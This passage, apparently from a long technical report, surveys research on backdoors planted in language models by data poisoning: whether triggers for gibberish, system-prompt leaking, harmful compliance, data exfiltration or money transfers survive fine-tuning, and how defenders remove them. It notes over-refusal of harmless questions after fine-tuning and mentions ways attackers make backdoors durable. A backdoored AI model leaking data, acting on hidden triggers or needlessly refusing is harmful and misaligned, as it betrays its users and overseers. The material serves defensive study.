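Some evidence comes from much longer training, though it concerns memorised text rather than backdoors. In the 1.5-billion-parameter run described earlier, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers near the beginning, then trained on about 150 billion tokens of other text. Most of the model's advantage on those questions disappeared, but a statistically significant part remained for questions that had appeared 144 times. If backdoors fade similarly, 100 billion clean tokens could erase a weakly learned backdoor but leave part of one that an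 attacker had repeated hundreds of times.

### What survives ordinary post-training

Developers already use a version of this method whenever they post-train a model whose pretraining data contained poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test it on models poisoned from the start, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained five models of 600 million to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

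They tried four attacks, each in its own set of models. In three, a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (and so leak confidential instructions), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth planted a bias with no trigger, such as a preference for HP printers over Epson, or the false belief that California is larger than Texas.

Every attack except harmful compliance still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the most robust. It worked on up to 100 percent of prompts, and it persisted when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001 percent of the data. The planted preferences also survived. Biases are easier to train away than backdoors only if the new data address them, and general chat data rarely include comparisons of products such as printers.

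The harmful-compliance backdoor may have failed because safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals. A freshly pretrained model tends to comply with such requests, so learning to refuse them requires large changes to the weights the payload depends on. Safety training doesn't oppose the gibberish backdoor in this way, because the model already answers clean prompts coherently and there is little to correct. Another possibility, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated payload in the first place, having trained on only about 5 percent of the data that the full OLMo models receive.

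The trigger no longer raised the rate of unsafe answers, but it often made the model's output incoherent, which didn't happen in unpoisoned models. A test that counted only unsafe answers would have missed that the trigger still had a strong effect.

Bordt and Pawelczyk planted the gibberish and prompt-leaking backdoors again in a newer OLMo model, and both worked. They tested the model before any safety tuning, so their result confirms that such backdoors are easy to plant but doesn't show that they last. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides newer evidence that some do last. Its backdoor in a four-billion-parameter agent had an ASR of 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7 percent at the end of post-training. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload.

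### Fine-tuning on clean examples

The most encouraging result for a user with a modest budget comes from Souly and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. They then continued fine-tuning it on ordinary instruction data, which contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests. By 100,000 examples, the attack success rate was near zero, however many poisoned examples they had used.

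This kind of fine-tuning can harm a model in other ways. In a separate run, the team fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, and its accuracy on 100 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, fell from 95 to 50 percent. They blame part of the drop on formatting, since the training data had no multiple-choice questions. The model also refused 29 percent of a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, up from 6 percent.

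Far less data is enough when the examples contradict the payload. To counter backdoors that switched the output to German, Souly and colleagues wrote examples of German questions answered in English. About 100 of these brought ASR below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but writing them required knowing that the payload was German, so a user who knows nothing about the backdoor can't use this method.

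Clean data that happens to cover the behaviour the payload targets may have the same effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning concerned harmful requests, and clean DPO then deactivated it at all three model sizes tested. The DPO data were human judgements about which of two answers is less harmful, so they were directly relevant to what the payload did. A user who doesn't know the payload can still improve the odds by including refusals of harmful requests in the clean data, since overriding refusals is an obvious goal for an attacker.

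Durability also varies widely between backdoors in the same model. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor in small models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. The payload was a refusal to answer. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean reviews, about as close to the poisoned task as clean data can get, and afterwards on maths and programming problems. The table gives ASR at each point for a simple backdoor, one that an attacker edits directly into the weights, and one designed to survive fine-tuning.

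| Backdoor | Model | At release | After clean reviews | After maths and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | under 30% |
| Simple | Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Simple | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Edited into weights | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Edited into weights | Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Edited into weights | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
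| Designed to last | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Designed to last | Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Designed to last | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simple backdoor almost disappeared in two of the three models after one round. It had never worked well in the largest model, so its disappearance there is less impressive. The edited backdoors were unreliable from the start. They hardly faded in the two larger models, but in the smallest one the attack success rate fell from 69 to 48 percent after the clean reviews. The backdoors designed to last kept 99 to 100 percent of their effect throughout, and reversing the order of the two rounds made almost no difference.

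With a fourth kind of backdoor, the ASR in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 100 to 4 percent after training on the clean reviews, then rose to 17 percent after training on the maths and programming problems. The reported rates are nearly all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test prompts, so some of that rise could be chance. Still, clean training on one task may partly restore a backdoor that clean training on another has suppressed, so an early drop in ASR may not mean the backdoor is gone.

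Fine-tuning on clean data has also failed to remove backdoors from agents. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that make an agent send a user's private data to an outside server. They fine-tuned backdoored models with three and seven billion parameters on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples of tool use, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90 percent. For web-browsing agents, they used the originally poisoned dataset with every malicious example removed, and ASR was still 100 percent.

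The agents got better at their real tasks at first, so a user watching only task performance would have thought the training was going well. However, the backdoors had been trained in heavily. Poisoned examples made up 50 percent of the original data in the tool-use test and 25 percent in the web test, far more than an attacker could usually get into a public dataset.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a model whose training data was 5 percent poisoned, rewarding it for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes, task success rose from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, while the attack success rate went from 99.7 to 99.6 percent. The trigger never appeared during this training. Even if it had, the reward would not have discouraged the payload much, because an agent can leak the data and still complete the task.

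A backdoor can also partly survive. In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a long enough input makes the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Before further training, the attack worked every time once the input was a few tokens over the threshold. After fine-tuning on the unrelated task of sorting news stories by topic, it worked about 40 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted news with 91.55 percent accuracy, compared with 91.68 percent for one that had never had a backdoor.

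Unlike most triggers, a length trigger can appear in ordinary data. Any long enough prompt with a normal answer trains the model not to produce the payload, so public data with many long prompts should work better against this backdoor than against one triggered by a secret phrase. A cautious user might include a wide range of input lengths for this reason alone, since it takes almost no extra effort.

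### What gradient similarity explains

Cui and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference between their backdoors. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of clean and poisoned examples, which is the dot product in the formula above divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The similarity was 0.20 for a simple backdoor whose ASR fell from 100 to 70 percent, and 0.60 for one designed to last, whose ASR stayed at 100 percent.

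They conclude that the simple backdoor faded because clean training conflicted with it. But the similarity of 0.20 is positive, so by the first-order formula, clean training should have strengthened both backdoors, the simple one less than the other. Forgetting would require a negative similarity, so something else must have caused the fading.

Part of the explanation may be where they measured similarity. Computing it over every weight takes a lot of compute, so they used gradients with respect to the token embeddings in the model's final layer, the lists of numbers that represent each token there. The weight gradients are these gradients multiplied by how strongly the embeddings depend on each weight. The paper's proof treats this factor as the same for clean and triggered prompts, but in practice it differs because the trigger changes what happens inside the model. A similarity of 0.20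 at the final layer could therefore correspond to a zero or negative similarity over all the weights.

Curvature is another candidate, and the bound that Cui and colleagues derive does allow for it:

L_b after training ≤ L_b before + (β/2)Δ² − υGΔs

Δ is the distance the weights move, s is the similarity, β limits the curvature, and υ and G are constants related to the size of the gradients. The bound guarantees that the backdoor won't weaken only when the last term is at least as large as the one before it, which means Δ ≤ 2υGs/β. If β, υ and G are the same, the guarantee covers three times the distance at a similarity of 0.60 as at 0.20. Beyond that distance the backdoor may weaken, so a simple backdoor could fade despite its positive similarity if fine-tuning moves the weights that far.

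That account fits the data, but two similarity values can't establish it. It's also of little direct use to someone cleaning a model, because calculating g_b requires the trigger and payload.

### Why clean performance reveals so little

Clean training stops changing a model once the clean loss is as low as it will go, and a model can reach that point with its backdoor intact. For example, a model with two weights, u and v, might have a clean loss of (u − 1)² and a loss on triggered examples of (u − 1)² + (v − 1)². The backdoored model has u = 1 and v = 1, where both losses are zero. A model without the backdoor might have u = 1 and v = 0. The clean loss is zero whenever u = 1, and its slope with respect to v is zero everywhere, so no amount of clean data will move v from 1 toward 0.

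Fine-tuning a language model on clean data can leave its backdoor intact. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model with the lasting backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100 percent. It classified 94.30 percent of reviews correctly, compared with 94.04 percent for a model that had never had a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor*'s news classifier is a similar case.

Training that pushes the model out of the valley can damage the backdoor, but it also damages useful skills. Cui and colleagues normally replayed 2,000 clean reviews in the maths and programming round for Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they left these out, the lasting backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) dropped from 100 to 67 percent, and accuracy on reviews dropped from 87.79 to 80.83 percent. Replay is meant to protect a model's abilities, but here it also protected the backdoor. Freezing part of the model likewise preserved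 both. A user who relies on clean data alone may have to choose between weakening the backdoor and keeping the model's skills.

In a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, a training step on clean text changes W by −η·δ·x_cᵀ, where η is the learning rate, x_c is the layer's input on that text, and δ is the error signal passed back from the output. If a trigger, such as the Latin ones in the Gaperon models, later produces the input x_t, the layer's output for it has changed by −η·δ·(x_c · x_t). The effect on the backdoor is therefore proportional to the overlap between the two inputs. If they are perpendicular, the layer responds to the trigger exactly as before.

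Near Gaperon's output, the triggers rely on many of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. Lasnier and colleagues found this at all three model sizes, where three to six of the top ten heads for the triggers were also in the top ten for the languages. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the shared heads that stood out for French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32. Training on clean French text keeps these heads working, which also helps the backdoor. Removing the shared heads is an unattractive alternative, because disabling them harmed German output with or without the trigger.

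In the middle of the network, from roughly layer 17 to layer 26, the detectors used by Kulumba and colleagues missed the trigger's signal. The signal there apparently lies along a direction that doesn't distinguish French from English. If other clean text doesn't produce activity along that direction either, the layer calculation implies that clean training will barely change this part of the backdoor.

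That last step is uncertain. When Kulumba and colleagues tried to confirm the geometry directly, they found that ordinary French has no stable direction in those layers, so they had nothing reliable to compare with. A signal perpendicular to the French–English difference can also still overlap with many other features of clean text. Both teams analysed finished models, so the obvious next experiment is to continue Gaperon's pretraining on clean text and measure ASR along the way.

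Clean training may be more likely to change the early layers, which recognise the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the three Latin words and found that four of the five other orders still triggered the backdoor at least 96 percent of the time, while the fifth, a full reversal, did so about 70 percent of the time. But scrambling the pieces within the words left almost no signal. The model seems to detect each word separately and then add up the evidence. Clean text that contains one of those words would activate part of the detector, and training on it might weaken the link to French. A broad corpus is more likely to include such text than a narrow one.

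## Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

A user who doesn't know the trigger can improve on training on clean data alone by planting a second backdoor and then training the model to ignore it, which often disables the hidden one as well. They can also change the weights directly, by blending them with a cleaner model's weights or resetting the parts that look suspect. In laboratory tests, both approaches have cut attack success rates (ASRs) from near 100 percent to below 10 percent. But both have left some backdoors working, and several of the best results depend on things that someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have.

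### Planting a known backdoor, then removing it

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a trigger and a harmless payload, such as the phrase "Chai Noor Strudel" and a switch to capital letters.
2. Train the model on ordinary text in which a small share of passages contain the trigger followed by the payload, until the planted backdoor works.
3. Train the model on fresh text in which a normal continuation follows the same trigger.

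The last step penalises the planted payload, which removes the planted backdoor. It also removes the hidden backdoor if both depend on the same weights. This is more likely to remove the hidden backdoor than retraining on clean text alone, because teaching a model to ignore one strange phrase should change the weights through which strange phrases affect its output.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, measured how much removing one backdoor also removes others. They used six base models with one to eight billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors, all triggered by three uncommon words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made the model describe something positive or negative, two made it write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two switched the output to capitals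 or lower case. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining, so the team added only the other six.

All the ordinary text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. To plant a backdoor, the researchers cut a passage off after 25 to 50 words and added the trigger and the payload. Each backdoor appeared in 1 percent of the passages, and 50 training steps were enough to plant it. To remove one, they inserted its trigger at a similar point in 1 percent of a fresh set of passages but kept the original text after it, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took 20 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, or about 84 million tokens. By the formula given earlier, that is under three GPU-hours for an eight-billion-parameter model, or about $6 at $2 per GPU-hour.

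As a control, they trained the same models on the same kind of text without any triggers. The backdoors worked as well as before, which shows that the triggered passages caused whatever removal occurred. This result is consistent with the slow fading that Souly and colleagues saw during continued pretraining, because their run used more than 40 times as many tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French backdoor, and so did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. Removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left the French one almost untouched. Most of these effects worked in both directions, but the two fixed-sentence backdoors kept an average ASR near 100 percent when the team removed other types, even though removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust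 mechanism than a change of style does. This is worrying because an attacker who wants a model to issue a particular command or insert a particular line of code also needs an exact string.

The Gaperon results come closest to a realistic test, because another team had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added, also reduced the ASR of both. A defender would do much the same, adding a new backdoor to a model that already has one and then unlearning the new one. Bouger and colleagues propose this as a defence for models that are already poisoned, but they did not test it on a backdoor that was unknown to them.

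Removal also spread further with a higher learning rate or with the trigger in more than 1 percent of the passages. A user could easily adjust both, though a higher learning rate is also more likely to damage the model's other abilities.

### Why removal spreads to some backdoors

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared what different removals do inside a model. Suppose the backdoor of interest is the French one. They give the model English text that ends with the French trigger and record the output of every attention head and every MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately). They do this before and after a removal, and calculate how much each component's output has changed. The result is a list of numbers, one per component. They make one list for the run that removed the French backdoor directly and another for a run that removed, say, the German one.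 The cross activation shift distance, or CASD, is the total difference between the lists:

CASD = Σ |shift in the German removal − shift in the French removal|

With only three components, if removing the German backdoor produced shifts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and removing the French one produced shifts of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the CASD would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.4. A low CASD means that removing the German backdoor changed the model's reaction to the French trigger about as much, and in the same components, as removing the French backdoor did.

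In Llama-3.1-8B, every run that disabled the French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300. As CASD fell, the ASR stayed high at first, then dropped sharply. Across the model's eight backdoors, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93, where 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together. In the larger Gaperon model, it was 0.72.

These correlations are limited evidence of what removes the backdoor, because a low CASD may be partly a result of the removal rather than its cause. Once the French trigger stops producing French, the later layers must be behaving differently, probably in much the same way as after a direct removal. CASD also compares only the sizes of the changes, so it doesn't distinguish between two runs that push a component equally far in opposite directions. And since calculating it requires the trigger, users can't use it to check whether an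 unknown backdoor has gone.

A more serious limitation is that all the triggers had the same form. The training may have taught the models only to ignore three odd words in the middle of ordinary text, which wouldn't help against a backdoor triggered by a topic, a date or an error message. In one small test, the researchers replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They caution that these two backdoors were a poor choice for the test, because others, such as the letter-case pair, influenced the French one more strongly to begin with. They also note that an attacker could design a backdoor that common removals don't affect.

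### Planting and unlearning in agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran the whole procedure with more varied triggers. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent with file, email and banking tools. The triggers were ordinary circumstances, namely the user's city, the network address, the language of the request, or a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting a folder of security keys, emailing an outsider and transferring money.

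They first installed an "original" backdoor, which stood for the attacker's. Then they planted another with a different trigger and a different payload, using transcripts from AgentDyn, a public benchmark for agents. In 15 of 115 experiments the second backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 turned out as follows, before any unlearning:

| Original backdoor | Runs | Effect of its trigger after planting |
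| --- | --- | --- |
| Erased | 56 | No longer sets off the original action |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still recognises the trigger but doesn't perform the original action, and sometimes performs the planted one |
| Partly survived | 10 | Occasionally sets off the original action |
| Persisted | 15 | Still often sets off the original action |

So planting new backdoors alone erased 56 percent of the original ones. It did much less in Bouger and colleagues' experiments, where Gaperon's French and German backdoors still worked after the team added six more. The difference may come from the share of training data that was poisoned, which was half in Huang and colleagues' planting data and 1 percent per backdoor in Bouger and colleagues' FineWeb-Edu text.

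The planted payload should be harmless because the attacker's trigger can be rerouted to it. In eight of the 19 cases, that trigger set off the planted action at least half the time. Huang and colleagues planted harmful actions because they were studying how backdoors interact. A user who copied them could end up with a model that transfers money in response to a trigger only the attacker knows.

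They then unlearned the planted backdoor by training the agent on examples that contained the planted trigger but showed the agent doing the user's task. Afterwards, the original backdoor's ASR was below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs. When the examples instead showed the agent saying it had noticed the trigger and declining to act on it, the ASR was below 5 percent in 14 of 18 runs, so plain task completion is the better choice. But planting had already suppressed many of the original backdoors in these runs, so 21 of 22 overstates the odds of removing one that persists after planting.

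The type of trigger also mattered. When both triggers were cities, or both were languages, planting a new backdoor always removed the original. This may be partly due to the experimental design. To measure recognition separately from action, the researchers had trained the agent to write a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before each harmful action. All triggers of one type shared the same phrase, which gave their backdoors a common step that planting could overwrite. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, so planting one backdoor of every type an attacker could plausibly use might work less well in practice.

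Backdoors were harder to erase when a model had several. In models with two to four, planting another backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 original ones (36 percent). Unlearning the planted backdoor still helped, leaving the originals below 5 percent in 19 of 21 cases.

A user may discover one of several backdoors, for instance with a scanner. Huang and colleagues simulated this by training agents to ignore one of the original triggers, and the success rates of 52 of the 60 other backdoors also fell below 5 percent. Most of the eight exceptions were in agents trained to ignore a network-address trigger. In one of these agents, a backdoor that transferred money when the request was in French still worked every time. Training away a known backdoor is worthwhile, but others may remain.

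A backdoor's durability also depended on how the poisoned examples were written. Five backdoors taught from transcripts by the model Kimi-K2.5 had survived planting with ASRs of 54 to 77 percent. When the team taught the same triggers and payloads from transcripts by Qwen3.7-Max, the new backdoors worked just as well at first, but planting erased four of the five. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but a user who tests the procedure on a practice backdoor may get a misleadingly good result if the attacker's examples produced a more durable one.

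Finally, the researchers looked inside an agent after planting a backdoor and then training the agent to unlearn it. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a layer's activity into the words it makes more likely. The agent now handled the original trigger normally, but words related to the backdoor still ranked among the top ten in some intermediate layers. Retraining had changed the agent's behavior without removing every trace of the backdoor, which makes the result harder to test.

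All of this evidence comes from one model in one test environment, but *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) provides support from several other models. Its method, Locphylax, also plants known backdoors in a compromised model and then fine-tunes the model to give normal answers. The paper reports that the planted and hidden backdoors gathered in the same region of the model's internal representations, which would explain why the fine-tuning affects both. The average ASR fell to 4.41 percent, but individual backdoors can still survive when the average is that low, as the agent experiments show.

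### Blending with a cleaner model

Early methods for removing backdoors by editing weights mostly targeted image and text classifiers. Fine-Pruning (2018) deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that only the backdoor uses them, then fine-tunes the model on clean data to repair the damage. Fine-mixing (2022) blends the backdoored weights with those of the clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset.

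*Lethe*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, develops the idea of blending. In its scenario, a company sends a trusted base model and its own training data to an outside firm for fine-tuning, and the model it gets back may contain a backdoor. The company takes about 10 percent of its clean data and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model with LoRA. It then merges that clean model with the suspect one. In the simplest form of merging, each weight becomes

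w = (1 − t) × w_suspect + t × w_clean

where t, between 0 and 1, sets the clean model's share. *Lethe* normally uses a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but both versions performed about equally well overall.

Merging can disable a backdoor completely while removing only part of it. Real networks aren't linear, but a simple linear calculation shows how this can happen. Write the suspect model as base + task + backdoor, and the clean model as base + task. Merging them with t = 0.5 gives base + task + half the backdoor. Suppose the payload would score 6 points below the normal answer without the backdoor. The full backdoor adds 10 points, putting the payload 4 points ahead, but half the backdoor adds only 5, leaving it 1 point behind. The merged model keeps its skill at the task because both models have learned it.

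*Lethe* also picks out keywords in each prompt and adds their definitions from WordNet, a public dictionary database, so that the model attends less to the trigger. This step doesn't change the weights, so the effect of merging alone is more relevant to retraining.

One attack that needed several trigger words at once made Llama-2-7B mislabel the emotion in a text every time. Merging alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100 to 12.9 percent, and adding definitions lowered it to 3.1 percent. The ASR was 14.0 percent after Fine-Pruning and still 100 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. With the complete method, the same attack had an ASR of 5.2 percent on Llama-2-13B and 1.7 percent on Llama-3-8B.

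A chat backdoor that spread its trigger over several turns of a conversation was harder to remove. The complete method reduced its ASR from 75 to 16 percent in the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who expects merging can prepare for it by training a clean model and subtracting it from the backdoored one. *Lethe* gives two different figures for the remaining ASR in this case, 8.59 and 15.3 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for the ordinary attack.

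Merging requires a trusted base model, which limits how much it can help someone who has downloaded a finished model. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the base model contains the backdoor too, and in the calculation above, any blend of the two models then includes the full backdoor. Merging can help only when the backdoor entered during post-training and the developer has released the base model.

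The user would also need substitutes for the developer's post-training data. In a similar test, the team had GPT-5 write 1,600 examples for the emotion task, based on five they chose by hand. The ASR was 6.7 percent with these examples and 3.1 percent with the real data. Public instruction data might also work, but a general assistant has to learn far more than how to assign six emotion labels.

### Resetting suspect parts

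*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a trusted model. To find out where fine-tuning stores a backdoor, Li and Kim first planted one in Llama-2-7B-Chat and then restored some of the original weights. Restoring the MLP weights removed the backdoor, but restoring the attention weights didn't. They had to restore the MLPs in at least 12 consecutive layers to remove it, and the backdoor still worked when they shuffled the MLP changes between layers.

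The fine-tuning had apparently stored many copies of the backdoor, any of which could produce the payload. This is compatible with the studies that traced Gaperon's backdoors to attention heads, because those studies identified which components carry the trigger's signal, while Li and Kim examined which changes to the weights were necessary. A backdoor can use attention heads that training has hardly changed. Gaperon's backdoors also came from pretraining, which may store them differently than fine-tuning does.

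With so many copies, a defender needs a way to find the relevant parts of every layer. Li and Kim's method, BD-VAX, does this by planting backdoors in copies of the suspect model:

1. Take 500 clean examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and make poisoned versions with an invented trigger and payload.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the clean examples alone and another on the clean and poisoned examples together.
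3. Subtract the first copy's weights from the second's. Both copies contain the hidden backdoor and have seen the same clean data, so most of what remains comes from learning the invented backdoor.
4. Repeat this with six different triggers and payloads, and score each MLP channel (roughly, one neuron and its connections).
5. Reset the channels with the highest scores to random values, and fine-tune the model on 200 clean examples to repair it.

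A channel's score is its average change across the six pairs, plus 0.01 times the average similarity in direction between those changes, with negative similarities counted as zero. Channels that help the model learn six different backdoors may also support the hidden one.

Li and Kim tested five kinds of trigger in Llama-2 chat models, with either an insult or a refusal as the payload. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the five triggers when the defender could edit all the weights. These averages are recalculated from the paper's individual results, because a few of its printed averages don't match them.

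| Payload | Model size | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Li and Kim's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult | 7 billion | 28% | 29% | 10% | 2% |
| Insult | 13 billion | 52% | 52% | 18% | 3% |
| Refusal | 7 billion | 82% | 83% | 46% | 7% |
| Refusal | 13 billion | 88% | 88% | 62% | 26% |

The averages for insults start low because two of the five attacks barely worked. The success rate of the strongest insult backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 95 to 8 percent. The main failure was with refusal backdoors in the same model, where 19 to 32 percent of triggered prompts still produced a refusal. The average for these refusals was lower, at 13 percent, when the backdoor was in a LoRA adapter and the defender edited only the adapter.

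Li and Kim also tried scoring channels by only the size of the change or only its direction. On one refusal backdoor, size alone left an ASR of 10.26 percent and direction alone left 77.04 percent, compared with 10.66 percent for the full score. So a simpler version of the method that uses only size would remove this backdoor about as well.

The method doesn't require the trigger, but in the tests the defender had some information that a real user would lack. Li and Kim built separate sets of invented backdoors for each family of attack, and a user facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know its family. In their illustration, the hidden backdoor makes the model answer "BadMagic" with "You are stupid!" and an invented one makes it answer "PurpleWolf" with "You are garbage!" Both produce insults, so they are much more alike than a backdoor that insults the user and one that steals a password.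 The share of channels to reset ranged from 3 percent in the smaller Llama to 8 percent in the larger one, and Mistral-7B also needed changes to some attention heads. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't test these settings on the hidden backdoor. They could plant a practice backdoor and see which setting removes it, but it might be easier to remove than the hidden one.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) got less favourable results when they retested BD-VAX in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. They used invented triggers and payloads that differed from the ones under test, and kept Li and Kim's setting for editing an adapter in the smaller Llama. Averaged over six backdoors, BD-VAX left an ASR of 38 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 28 percent in Qwen3-4B, still far lower than the 69 and 65 percent left by fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. Better settings for these models might have improved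 the result, but a user whose model has a hidden backdoor would have trouble finding them.

*Plato's Form* (2026) introduces a related method, ProtoPurify, which compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to build a prototype, a typical pattern of the weight changes that backdoors cause. It finds the layers of a suspect model that match the prototype most closely and suppresses only the matching part of their weights. In tests on two instruction-tuned models, it balanced removing backdoors with preserving performance better than six other defences. A service could prepare the prototypes once and use them for many customers. But a prototype only matches backdoors similar to those used to build it, so the method may miss an unusual one.

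### If a scan has found the trigger

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, requires no training, but it needs the trigger and the rule for where to insert it in a prompt. It therefore cannot be used alone against a completely unknown backdoor, though it could follow a scan that recovers triggers, such as Microsoft's.

The defender runs about 100 prompts through the model with and without the trigger, and averages the model's internal activity for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction, b, that represents the backdoor. The defender could then edit each layer so that it never writes along b, but this simple edit also weakens refusals, because b overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests.

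NEEDLE avoids much of that damage by estimating four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. It takes u, the part of b that lies outside those directions, and changes each output matrix W to

W − u(bᵀW) / |u|²

For example, let b = (0.6, 0.8) and let the only refusal direction be (1, 0), so u = (0, 0.8). Suppose a layer would write (1, 1) without the edit. Its component along b is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The edit subtracts 1.4 × (0, 0.8) / 0.64 = (0, 1.75), which leaves (1, −0.75). The component along b is then 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the refusal component is still 1. NEEDLE applies this edit to layers 12 to 34 in turn, with a small correction after each one because changes in earlier layers affect the inputs to later layers.

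The average attack success rate fell from 99.5 to 1.67 percent in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.08 to 5.00 percent in Qwen3-4B. Li and Kim's finding of many copies is compatible with a single direction per layer capturing so much of the backdoor, since different layers can all write along similar directions. Blocking the direction would then stop the copies without having to locate them.

NEEDLE did worst when the payload was a refusal, leaving an attack success rate of up to 15.5 percent. Such a backdoor closely resembles the refusals that NEEDLE is meant to preserve, so it is hard to remove the backdoor without affecting them.

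Kim and colleagues also tested the alternative of training on the known trigger, which *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025) had introduced as overwrite supervised fine-tuning. That paper also introduced a two-stage version for unknown triggers, which first simulates the trigger. Kim and colleagues inserted the real trigger into 100 Alpaca prompts, kept the normal answers and fine-tuned the models on the resulting pairs. This reduced the ASR of the insult and refusal backdoors to 1 percent or less, but a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code still had an ASR of 84 to 92 percent.

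The likely reason is that this backdoor required both the trigger and a request for code. Few Alpaca prompts ask for code, so the model already answered most of the training examples normally, which left nothing in them for training to correct. Knowing the trigger is therefore not always enough. For the same reason, planting a known backdoor and unlearning it may not remove a hidden one that works only in certain tasks. Someone who plans to use a model for programming should include programming tasks in both the planting and the unlearning data.

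None of the teams in the table below tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

| Work | What the user must know or have | Public data used | Largest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouger and colleagues | The trigger of one backdoor, which the user may have planted | 84 million tokens of FineWeb-Edu for each removal | 8 billion |
| Huang and colleagues | Nothing about the hidden backdoor | Agent transcripts from AgentDyn | 8 billion |
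| *Lethe* | A trusted base model and clean examples of the task | About 10% of the task's training data, and WordNet | 13 billion |
| Li and Kim | No trigger, but a suitable share of channels to reset and, in their tests, the family of attack | About 3,200 Alpaca examples | 13 billion |
| Kim and colleagues | The trigger and where to insert it | About 100 prompts with and without the trigger, and 100 pairs of responses to harmful requests | 12 billion, with the main results at 4 billion |

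## Removing political censorship and slant

Political censorship is easier to target than a hidden backdoor because the user knows roughly which topics to cover. The best-documented attempt, on DeepSeek-R1, removed almost all of the model's refusals and stock patriotic answers. The accuracy of the new answers is less clear. Models retrained for other purposes often keep some of the slant.

### Measuring refusal, denial, omission and favourable framing

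In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. The questions concerned events censored on Chinese social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

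They identified refusals by searching short responses for typical refusal phrases. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

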